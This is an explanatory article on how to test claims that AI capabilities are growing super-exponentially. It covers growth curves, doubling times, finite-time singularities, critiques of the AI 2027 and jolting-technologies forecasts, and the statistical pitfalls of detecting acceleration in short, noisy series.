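# Testing claims of super-exponential AI progress against historical technology performance data

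## How progress in a technology is measured and plotted

Engineers and economists track a technology's progress with a performance series, a set of dated measurements of how well or how cheaply it does a fixed job. In many of these series, the measured quantity multiplies by roughly the same factor every year, which is exponential growth. Some forecasters hold that artificial intelligence (AI) is improving super-exponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Testing this claim requires both evidence about AI and methods for reading growth curves, which researchers developed by studying older technologies.

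### Transistor counts and the logarithmic scale

The best-known performance series tracks the number of transistors, tiny electronic switches, on a computer chip. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, plotted it in 1965 from a handful of data points and guessed that growth would continue at the same pace for at least ten years, and it has done so for more than fifty. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), the count has doubled about every two years since 1970.

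A quantity that doubles every two years doubles 25 times in fifty years, growing by a factor of about 33 million. On an ordinary chart, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, such a series is almost unreadable because the last two years fill the upper half of the chart and the first forty years lie within about the bottom 3 percent. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one thousand to ten thousand is as tall as the step from one million to ten million. The quantity then climbs the same height every two years, so its plot is a straight line, with a steeper slope for faster growth.

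On a logarithmic scale, the plot curves upward if the proportional growth rate is rising and downward if it is falling. On an ordinary chart, both cases can curve upward in much the same way.

Few technologies have a unit as easy to count as the transistor. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, note that no single number describes the performance of a computer, which has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price. They use inflation-adjusted unit cost instead, but concede that even this measure is not consistent over time, since a transistor in a modern chip behaves quite differently from an early stand-alone one. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, use "intensive" measures such as energy density, so that a technology doesn't seem to improve just because someone built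 a bigger one. The choice of measure matters a lot for AI, which has no natural unit of ability.

### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate of a series is its proportional increase per unit of time. If a quantity grows by a fraction r each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + r)^T. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

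where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 10 percent a year means a doubling about every 7.3 years. Growth of 41 percent a year means a doubling every two years, which is the transistor case. The formula also runs backward, since r = 2^(1/T) − 1, and short doubling times turn into startling yearly figures: a quantity that doubles every seven months grows to about 3.3 times its size in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months to about ten times.

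Researchers report growth rates in different ways. Many fit the curve Q(t) = Q(0) · exp(kt) and report k, the slope of the line when the vertical axis shows natural logarithms. This slope is related to the yearly growth rate r by k = ln(1 + r), and the doubling time is ln 2 / k. The two rates hardly differ for slow technologies, since yearly growth of 3 percent gives a slope of 2.96 percent. The gap is much larger for fast ones, since a quantity that doubles every year has yearly growth of 100 percent and a slope of 69 percent. Basnet and Magee report slopes of 3 to 65 percent a year across 28 fields of technology, which correspond to doubling times from about 23 years down to about 13 months.

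### S-curves and frontier series

Exponential growth has no ceiling, and most real things do. An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a limit. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve,

h(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection point, the date at which the curve stands at half its ceiling and stops steepening on an ordinary chart. Its growth rate at any moment is k · (1 − h/L). A technology at a tenth of its ceiling therefore still grows at nine tenths of its original rate, and someone looking at noisy data from that period would have little reason to suspect a ceiling at all. At the halfway mark the growth rate has fallen by half, and on a logarithmic scale the bend is plain. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technological trends and found growth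 curves, the family to which the S-curve belongs, still among the most popular tools. They add that the success of such a forecast depends on picking a suitable curve, and this is just what early data make difficult.

Successive S-curves can also combine into growth that looks exponential. When one design nears its limit, another may be starting to improve, so the technology as a whole keeps advancing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models this as a fixed number of S-curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, but its growth rate drops as each component saturates, and it levels off after the last inflection point. The combined curve therefore stays straight on a logarithmic scale only while new S-curves keep arriving.

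The trend also depends on which products are plotted. Companies release cheap, small and outdated models alongside their best, and a trend through all of them reflects the market more than the state of the art. A frontier series keeps only results better than every earlier one. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) measures long-term improvement this way, using what it terms "non-dominated" performers, and Ge and colleagues do something similar for AI. Of the 28 AI models tested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, they fit their curves only to the 15 that METR labels state of the art. A frontier series can never fall, and it keeps lucky measurements along with good ones, so errors can push it up but not down. It also has few points, which makes a bend in the trend hard to establish.

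### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law, in the general form that students of technology use, makes performance depend on time alone. If y is the cost of one unit and t is the date, then

y = B · exp(−mt)

where B and m are constants. Cost falls by the same proportion every year, whatever anyone does.

Theodore Wright's law is older. In 1936 he found that the cost of an airplane fell as a power of the number already built:

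y = B · x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units made to date. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so when w = 0.32 the cost falls by about 20 percent. The usual explanation is learning by doing. Basnet and Magee note that Wright studied fixed airplane designs, which got cheaper as workers gained experience and better tools, whereas Moore compared successive new designs.

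The two laws appear to disagree about why technologies improve, and yet on most data they give the same answer. The political scientist Devendra Sahal showed why in 1979. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially, x = A · exp(gt). Then t = ln(x/A) / g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

y = B · (x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. In numbers: if cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, then the cost falls 20 percent every three years, about 7 percent a year, and plots as a straight line against time.

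Nagy and colleagues checked this on 62 technologies. In almost every case production grew roughly exponentially, and the measured w was close to m/g. Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found much the same with 51 products and technologies. They explain that separating the two laws would take production that grows irregularly, which their data rarely contain. Some evidence favors time over production as the predictor of cost. Lafond and colleagues cite work in which costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

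If Wright's law is correct, then m = w · g, and cost falls faster per year when production grows faster, even if the gain from each doubling of production stays the same. A plot of cost against time would then bend because production growth had sped up. AI developers have greatly increased the resources they put in, so a bend in the curve for AI would not by itself show that the technology had become easier to improve.

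### The claim that AI is super-exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued for decades that the growth rate of computing power itself rises. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, describes Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" as an envelope of successive S-curves and hypothesizes that AI's acceleration is increasing. He tested his method only on simulated data, however, and ordinary exponential growth also meets his criterion, a positive third derivative. The most influential version of the claim is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI progress speeds up sharply during 2027. It relies on the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. The group reasons that if an AI will one day outperform humans at tasks of every length, the trend "must shoot to infinity in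 finite time". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes progress on software tasks with easily checked results as already super-exponential. Ge and colleagues, who doubt such claims, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and put its inflection point in June 2025. Such a curve can rise only to twice its June 2025 level, and horizons have since gone far past that. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that at 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own internal work. This bears more on whether benchmarks represent real work than on the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project has also marked down its own forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's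 pace, and later at about 75 percent.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people "strongly disagree" about how far to expect a super-exponential trend in time horizons, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". A comparison of two curves illustrates the effect. According to METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the newest models complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) summarizes the update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The first curve keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The second also takes 3.6 months to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The 10 percent is only illustrative, and the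 calculation assumes a working year of 50 weeks.

| Months after November 2026 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 week | 1 week |
| 6 | 3.2 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| 12 | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 24 | 2 years | 28 years |
| 30 | 6.5 years | 2,600 years |
| 36 | 20 years | no finite value |

The last entry is the sum of the shrinking intervals. Adding 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 and so on gives 36 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. No real system will follow that formula to the end, but well before then the two curves differ by the gap between an AI that can take on a two-year project and one that can take on a career's worth of work.

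The curves are nearly impossible to tell apart for the first year, and after twelve months they differ by a factor of 1.4. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon tests to include more long tasks, the upper confidence limit for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was still 2.3 times the central estimate. Errors that large on each model could hide the whole difference between the curves.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they call for an industry-wide pause or a deliberate slowing of frontier development. Besides time horizons, they rely on several kinds of evidence, the most important being METR's estimate that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. A doubled rate could be the start of a continuing acceleration or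 a one-time increase to a new steady rate.

Claims of super-exponential AI progress raise two separate questions. The first is whether AI's performance series bend upward on a logarithmic scale by more than noise and the choice of measure could explain. The second is whether earlier technologies showed similar speed or acceleration.

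## What counts as faster than exponential growth

An upward bend on a logarithmic scale has an exact meaning. If y(t) is a technology's performance at time t, and y′ is the speed at which it is rising, the growth rate at that moment is

g(t) = y′(t) / y(t)

which is also the slope of ln y. Growth is super-exponential if g rises, and the doubling time, ln 2 / g(t), then shrinks.

Some authors use a stricter definition. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies models in which AI speeds up its own development, and he counts growth as super-exponential only if it eventually overtakes every exponential, however steep. This requires the growth rate to pass every fixed level. If a technology's growth rate climbs from 20 to 40 percent a year and then stays at 40, its growth is super-exponential during the climb under the ordinary definition, but never under Ord's. Measurements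 cover a limited period, so they can show whether the growth rate rose during that period, but not whether growth meets Ord's definition.

### The candidate curves

The table lists the formulas with a rising growth rate that researchers commonly try, and includes the plain exponential for comparison. The letters a, b, c, C, p, τ and t₀ are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate at time t | Infinite at a finite date? |
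|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ln y = a + bt | b | No |
| Piecewise exponential | ln y = a + bt, plus c(t − τ) after the break date τ | b, then b + c | No |
| Log-augmented | ln y = a + t(b + c ln t) | b + c + c ln t | No |
| Quadratic in logs | ln y = a + bt + ct² | b + 2ct | No |
| Power law in logs | ln y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | bp(t + t₀)^(p−1) | No |
| Double exponential | ln y = a + b · exp(ct) | bc · exp(ct) | No |
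| Hyperbolic | y = C / (t₀ − t) | 1 / (t₀ − t) | Yes, at t₀ |

A piecewise exponential speeds up once. Its doubling time might drop from seven months to five at the break date and then stay at five. The version in the table joins the two lines at the break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tries two unconnected lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all others, so that performance can jump as well as grow faster.

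With a quadratic in logs, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, for example from 20 percent to 25 to 30. With a double exponential, the growth rate grows exponentially. Kurzweil favored this curve, and its simplest form is a fixed number raised to a power that keeps doubling: 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million, at equal time intervals. Hyperbolic growth is more extreme. Ten years before t₀ the quantity grows at 10 percent a year, and one year before t₀ it grows at 100 percent. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until t₀, so it takes half as long as the previous doubling.

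The names of these curves can mislead because they depend on what the researcher plots. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits its curves to the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Its "exponential" is therefore a double exponential when the horizons are measured in hours of work, and its "hyperbolic" curve, ln y = a + b/(t₀ − t), eventually grows faster than any ordinary hyperbola.

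Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, put exponential growth and its neighbors into a single formula:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches 0, this turns into exp(α + βt), which is ordinary exponential growth. Differentiating the formula shows what λ controls:

y′ = β · y^(1−λ)

When λ is 0, the speed of improvement is proportional to the level already reached. When λ is 1, the speed is constant and the curve is a straight line. When λ is between 0 and 1, doubling the level less than doubles the speed, so the growth rate falls. When λ is negative, doubling the level more than doubles the speed, and growth is super-exponential. The hyperbola in the table has λ = −1.

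When λ is negative, the bracket in the formula shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the date −(α + 1/λ)/β, where y becomes infinite. The doubling time falls linearly toward that date, by |λ| · ln 2 years per year. At λ = −0.1, for example, a doubling time of seven years would reach zero in about a century.

The formula lets a researcher test exponential growth by estimating one number, λ, and checking whether it differs from zero. Nagy and colleagues did this for records of computing, storage and communication reaching back to the nineteenth century. But the formula excludes double exponentials and quadratics in logs, and every super-exponential curve it includes becomes infinite at some date. A negative estimate of λ is therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth in the data, but the infinity comes from the choice of formula.

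*Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexperonential population growth models* (2016) analyzes an equation that fills this gap:

y′ = μ · y · (ln y)^γ

where μ is a positive constant and y starts above 1. With γ = 0 growth is exponential, with γ = 1/2 it is quadratic in logs, and with γ = 1 it is a double exponential. Above γ = 1, y becomes infinite in finite time.

### Finite-time singularities

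Mathematicians call a date at which a formula becomes infinite a finite-time singularity. Ord gives the general test. If a quantity's speed of improvement depends only on its level, y′ = f(y), then a small gain dy takes a time dy/f(y). The climb from a starting level y₀ to infinity takes the sum of all these times,

t* = ∫ dy / f(y), from y₀ to infinity

and there is a singularity if this total is finite. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many take forever. Under hyperbolic growth each takes half as long as the one before, and the total is finite. Under double exponential growth with y′ = y ln y, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit. So growth can be super-exponential without a singularity at any date.

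The best-known singularity forecast dates from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula of this type to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. The formula predicted that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. According to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the 1960 paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The formula's projections were fairly accurate through the 1980s but began to fail around 1993, as people chose to have fewer children. When the date came, the world's population was a little over 8 billion. A close fit to past data and about three decades of successful projections did not ensure that the formula would keep working once the process behind the growth changed.

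Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach a singularity. He defends such formulas as approximations over a limited period, in the way that an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve. But he also argues that singular growth is harder to get than the equations suggest. In a continuous equation, improvement feeds back into further improvement instantly, whereas an AI system has to help build a successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time each of these cycles takes the generation time.

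Infinitely many trips fit into a finite period only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. Ord's illustration comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers had taken over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling took two years, the researchers would then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, and speeds would become infinite after four years. But if each trip takes at least a month, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so there is no singularity. The doubling time could still shrink toward zero if the gain per trip kept increasing. Shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence of super-exponential growth, but little evidence of a singularity.

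### When each doubling takes 10 percent less time

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, modeled super-exponential growth in time horizons by making each doubling take 10 percent less time than the last. Lifland gave this pattern a 45 percent probability and Jurkovic 40 percent. They pointed out that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months over 2019–2025, though on few data points. They also thought that, for humans at least, going from one-month to two-month tasks was a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

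Let T be the length of the first doubling and s the fraction by which each later one shrinks. The nth doubling is complete at

t = T · (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

As n grows, (1 − s)^n vanishes and t approaches T/s. With a first doubling of 7 months and a 10 percent reduction, infinity arrives at 70 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist rearranged the sum to give the level at any date. For these numbers it is

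y(t) = y(0) · (1 − t/70)^(−6.58)

with t in months. This is a member of the λ family, with λ = −0.152, so a forecaster who adopts the 10 percent rule has adopted a formula with a singularity.

For a long time the formula's growth looks unremarkable. After 35 months, halfway to the date when it reaches infinity, it has produced about 6.6 doublings, against 5 for an exponential that doubles every 7 months, a difference of a factor of about three. The next table compares the number of doublings over time with that of other curves that also double once in the first 7 months and reach about 6.6 doublings by month 35.

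| Curve | Month 7 | Month 35 | Month 63 | Month 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Piecewise exponential, doubling every 5 months after month 7 | 1 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| Quadratic in logs | 1 | 6.6 | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| Double exponential | 1 | 6.6 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Each doubling 10 percent shorter | 1 | 6.6 | 21.9 | Infinite |

Up to month 35, the three smooth super-exponential curves stay within 8 percent of each other, a much smaller gap than the error on any one model's time horizon. By month 63, the last curve is more than 140 times as high as the quadratic. The critique reports a similar case with real data, in which the shrinking-doubling formula and a quadratic in logs, each with three free constants, fit METR's 2025 measurements almost equally well. The shrinking-doubling curve became infinite before 2030, while the quadratic gave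 a horizon of a few months for 2030.

The critique also objects that the singularity date, T/s, does not depend on the starting level. With the forecast's central values, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. One reader cut the starting value in the forecast's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median arrival of 2035 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The physicist accepts that the formula could serve as an approximation over a short period, but finds no evidence for this particular shape. The forecast does not explain why it uses 10 percent, and a value of 5 percent would double the time to infinity.

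### The jolting technologies hypothesis

Orban's "jolting technologies hypothesis" about AI uses a positive third derivative (y‴ > 0) as its criterion. This doesn't distinguish super-exponential from exponential growth, because the third derivative of exp(kt) is k³ · exp(kt), which is positive whenever k is positive. Much slower curves also meet the criterion. For example, t³ has a constant third derivative of 6, although its growth rate, 3/t, keeps falling. A logistic S-curve meets the criterion below about 21 percent of its ceiling and again above about 79 percent, where growth is slowing.

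Orban writes that he does not use "superexponential" in its everyday sense of faster than exponential. He then names t · exp(kt) as another form of super-exponential growth. Its growth rate, k + 1/t, falls toward k, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

To compare technologies he divides the third derivative by the level, which gives k³ for an exponential, and he also defines a ratio without units:

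J = (y‴ · y) / (y′ · y″)

where y″ is the acceleration. For exp(kt) the powers of k cancel and J is 1, whatever the growth rate. For the hyperbola 1/(t₀ − t), the three derivatives have numerators 1, 2 and 6, and J is 6/(1 × 2) = 3. For t · exp(kt) it is always below 1. The informative threshold for this ratio is therefore 1, whereas a positive third derivative only puts a growing, accelerating curve above 0. A more direct test needs no third derivative at all, since the growth rate rises exactly when y · y″ is greater than (y′)². This is an advantage with real data, because every further derivative magnifies the noise in the measurements.

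Orban calls a positive third derivative "necessary but not sufficient" for shrinking doubling times, since it must also be large enough relative to the lower derivatives. In his next paragraph, however, he describes shrinking doubling times as a direct consequence of a positive third derivative.

Orban generated artificial series with exponential, logistic and jolting patterns, added noise, and ran a detector that combines several signs of a jolt. At low noise it caught 95 percent of true jolts and raised false alarms in 5 percent of the other cases. At medium noise the figures were 92 and 8 percent, and at high noise 85 and 15 percent. If the exponential series counted among the other cases, the detector must have relied on something besides the sign of the third derivative, which is also positive for exponential growth. A 15 percent false-alarm rate is a serious weakness if jolts are rare.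 If one technology in ten were jolting, more than 60 percent of the alarms at high noise would be false.

Orban's paper said that confirming the hypothesis would require real data. A few days after publishing it, Orban announced in *Jolting Technologies Hypothesis Confirmed in Real-Time* (2025) that METR had supplied the data, with a doubling time that had "dropped from 7 months → 4 months". In the METR post he quoted, seven months was the estimate for METR's own software tasks, and four months was the median across nine other benchmarks, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, whose doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. Because the two numbers are for different tasks, they don't show a drop, and METR described the rates as generally similar. The post's one piece of evidence for acceleration was that recent models such as OpenAI's o3 were above the old trend on METR's own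 tasks. But a few points above a trend fit a single change of pace as well as they fit a continuing acceleration.

### How the choice of measure changes the curve

Curvature also depends on which quantity the researcher plots. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Similarly, the logarithm of a double exponential is a plain exponential, so taking logarithms can remove super-exponential growth, and undoing a logarithm can create it.

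Raising a measure to a positive power changes its slope on a logarithmic scale but does not create, remove or move a bend. If y grows exponentially, for example, so does y², at twice the rate. But researchers often plot an AI score directly, as if it were already a logarithm. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single ability score that combines many benchmarks. Squaring such a score would keep the models in the same order but turn a straight line into an upward curve, so a claim that a benchmark score is accelerating requires a reason for preferring one scale to another.

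The choice of measure can even produce a singularity. Suppose a product costs $100 and gets $10 cheaper every year, so that it is free after ten years. The price falls linearly, but the number of units that $100 buys grows hyperbolically, from 1 at the start to 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and infinity after ten. Ord gives a similar example with reliability. If a machine's success rate climbs to 100 percent, its average time between failures goes to infinity on the same date. He compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that disappears under a different system of measurement.

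Ord regards METR's time horizon as somewhat like a time between failures. An AI with an infinite horizon would complete tasks of the benchmark's kind, at any length, with perfect reliability. It could still lack abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, and another system could do the same tasks with far less computation.

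## Telling growth curves apart in noisy data

Real measurements scatter around any curve, so a researcher testing for super-exponential growth has to work out how much bend the scatter alone could produce. The researcher starts with a null curve, here the plain exponential ln y = a + bt, and keeps it unless the data count strongly against it. The researcher also writes down the rival curves, ideally before anyone looks at the plot, and a noise model, which describes how measurements depart from the curve. After fitting every curve to the same data, the researcher compares the fits, with an allowance for the extra constants in the more flexible curves. Finally, the researcher checks the predictions against data not used in the fitting.

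The simplest alternative to an exponential is a quadratic in logs, which adds a single term, ct², to the straight line. The growth rate then rises by 2c every year, so c measures how much the line bends. The noise model usually gets less attention than the choice of curve, but it can affect the result more.

### Three models of the noise

Ordinary regression assumes independent errors. Each measurement of ln y misses the trend by a new random amount with standard deviation σ, so a model scoring above the trend this month doesn't help predict whether next month's will. This assumption suits pure measurement error, such as luck on a small set of test questions, better than it suits technology records. When Nagy and colleagues examined the errors left over from straight-line fits to their information technology records, they found that the assumptions of independence and a straight trend both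 failed.

They allowed errors to persist instead. In their model, the covariance of the errors at two dates t and t′ is

σ² · exp(−|t − t′| / ρ)

where ρ sets how long a departure from the trend lasts. Errors at dates ρ apart have a correlation of 0.37, and errors much further apart are almost unrelated. The series strays from its curve for a while and then comes back. AI scores could behave like this if, for example, neighboring models take the same test and its flaws affect them alike.

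In a random walk with drift, the series never comes back. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write this model as

ln y(t) = ln y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average step and n(t) is a random shock. Adding up the steps gives

ln y(t) = ln y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

The first two terms are the same exponential trend as before. But each measurement now includes every shock since the start, so a lucky discovery raises all later values. In another version, part of each shock carries over into the next step, which can happen when each data point is an average over a year.

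A random walk, which is a running sum of random shocks, wanders slowly up and down, and over a short period this looks like a curve. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that subtracting a fitted straight line from a random walk leaves a false wave about 0.83 times as long as the whole sample, which often looks like a single long bow on a plot. Their *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (1983) showed that a straight line fitted to a random walk with no drift "explains" about 44 percent of the variation, however long the series is, and that the conventional tests are strongly biased toward finding a trend. According to Nelson and Kang, a standard correction for correlated errors only partly fixes this.

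A random walk with drift can appear to curve even though its underlying growth rate never changes. Over many such series of 20 evenly spaced measurements, adding a quadratic term removes more than a third of the total squared scatter around the straight line, compared with about an eighteenth if the errors were independent. A researcher who treats the random walk as independent scatter and runs the ordinary test at the 5 percent level will find "significant" curvature about half the time, upward and downward equally often.

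Methods that look for abrupt changes have the same weakness. *Generalised mixed effects models for changepoint analysis of biomedical time series data* (2024) reports that autocorrelation, the correlation of errors over time, generally increases false positives in methods not designed for it. In the simulations of *Most recent changepoint detection in Panel data* (2016), every method became less accurate as the correlation rose, because more correlated data contain less information about where the changes are.

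Checking the noise model against the data is of limited use when a series is short. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, found that standard F tests do a poor job of distinguishing trends from random walks, but that the Durbin–Watson statistic is informative. This statistic is the sum of squared changes between successive errors, divided by the sum of squared errors. It is near 2 for independent errors and falls toward 0 for a long random walk. With 20 points, however, it is typically somewhat below 1 for a random walk and somewhat above 1 when neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the two ranges overlap heavily. Farmer and Lafond had many cost series of only 15 or 20 points and judged most of them too short for formal tests of whether shocks are permanent, so they pooled evidence from dozens of technologies. AI series are often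 just as short.

Assuming the worst about the noise is also risky. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) reports simulations in which the test detects fewer real changes as the assumed autocorrelation increases. For small changes, the detection rate falls almost to zero even when the assumed autocorrelation is moderate.

### How much acceleration a short series can reveal

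A line can imitate part of a parabola, so only the part it cannot imitate carries information about the bend. For n evenly spaced points over T years, that part of t² has a mean square of about T⁴/180. With independent errors, the standard error of c, which is the typical size of the error in its estimate, is therefore about

σ · √(180/n) / T²

With 20 models over three years and a scatter of 0.3 in natural logs (typical measurements miss the trend by about 35 percent), the standard error of c, the coefficient on time squared, is 0.3 × 3 / 9 = 0.1. By the usual convention, an estimate is significant if it is about two standard errors or more from zero. Here that means c = 0.2, or a growth rate that rises by 0.4 every year. If performance doubles every six months on average, the doubling time has to shrink from about 10.6 months at the start to 4.2 months at the end to reach that threshold.

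Correlated errors make growth curves harder to tell apart. The next table repeats the calculation with the same period, number of models and scatter of 0.3. For the random walk, 0.3 is the scatter around the best-fitting straight line.

| Noise model | Standard error of c | Doubling time at the start | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.10 | 10.6 months | 4.2 months |
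| Neighboring errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.14 | 16 months | 3.7 months |
| Random walk with drift | 0.22 | 15 years | 3 months |

Under the random walk, in other words, progress would have to start from a near standstill before the bend stood out from the noise.

Even these figures are optimistic, because if the true c is exactly two standard errors from zero, about half of all samples will give a smaller estimate and miss the threshold. To detect the bend four times in five with independent errors, c has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the doubling time has to shrink from 15 months to under 4. A scatter of 0.3 may also be too low for time horizons. METR's upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate, which implies an error of more than 0.4 if it is the usual 95 percent limit.

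If progress followed the 10 percent rule in the AI 2027 forecast, starting from a 7-month doubling time, the formula would reach its singularity after 70 months. With data on 20 models spread over the first 35 months, the estimate of c would average about 1.7 standard errors from zero, even if the errors were independent. A researcher would fail to detect the acceleration more often than not.

Waiting for a longer record helps far more than testing more models. With independent errors, doubling the number of models over the same period cuts the standard error of the curvature estimate by 29 percent, while spreading the original number over twice the period cuts it by 75 percent. With random-walk noise, extra models within the same period hardly help, since they only sample the same random path more densely.

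Climate scientists have the same difficulty with much longer records. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) fitted models with abrupt changes to four global temperature records for 1850–2023 and found limited evidence that warming had accelerated since the 1970s. According to UC Santa Cruz (2024), they also published the minimum change that would be detectable in the years up to 2040, and Beaulieu stressed that warming itself is not in doubt. A study that finds no acceleration in AI should likewise report the smallest acceleration it could have detected, because even a large one can go undetected in a short series. Epoch AI gives a similar caution about one of its measures, which has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

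### Comparing fits to the same data

The standard comparison uses the likelihood, L, which is the probability density that a fitted curve and its noise model together assign to the observed measurements. If L₀ belongs to the exponential and L₁ to a curve that contains the exponential as a special case, the likelihood ratio statistic is

LR = 2 (ln L₁ − ln L₀)

The more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so LR is never negative. If the true curve is exponential and there are plenty of data, LR follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra constant. With one extra constant, LR exceeds 3.84 in 5 percent of cases.

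For independent, normally distributed errors, the statistic reduces to n · ln(S₀/S₁), where S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared errors around the two curves. With 20 points, the quadratic must reduce the sum of squared errors by about 17 percent to pass the threshold, or by 21 percent under an exact test for small samples.

The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. That hypothesis includes both a growth curve and a noise model, so a small p-value is evidence against the combination. If the researcher assumes independent errors but the real ones are correlated, the test may reject the null because of the correlation rather than a bend in the curve. The test also cannot compare a double exponential with a hyperbola, because neither is a special case of the other.

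Information criteria can compare any set of curves fitted to the same data. If k is the number of constants a researcher estimates, including those in the noise model, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k · ln n − 2 ln L

and the researcher picks the curve with the lowest value. Under Nagy and colleagues' noise model, an exponential has four constants (two for the trend, plus σ and ρ), and a two-piece exponential has six. They prefer BIC because its penalty for extra constants is larger.

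With short series, however, BIC is less strict than the 5 percent test. For one extra constant, the test favors the curve when LR is above 3.84, AIC when it is above 2, and BIC when it is above ln n. For 20 points, ln n is 3.0, and it exceeds 3.84 only from 47 points on. With 20 points, if the truth is exponential and the errors are independent, AIC still picks the quadratic about 20 percent of the time and BIC about 12 percent. Both criteria only rank the curves being compared, and the best of these may still fit the data badly.

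Neither formula corrects a wrong noise model, but a researcher can build correlated errors into the likelihood. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) subtracts a fraction φ of the previous value from each value, where φ is the estimated correlation between neighboring errors. The remaining errors are roughly independent, so the ordinary likelihood calculation works. The paper uses this method to test whether the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide has accelerated.

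Bayesian comparison multiplies the odds a researcher gave two curves before seeing the data by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the curves' average likelihoods. Each average is taken over the values of the curve's constants that the researcher considered plausible beforehand. A curve that could have fitted almost any data has a low average, so flexibility is penalized without a separate formula. BIC is a rough approximation to this calculation under one particular set of vague prior beliefs.

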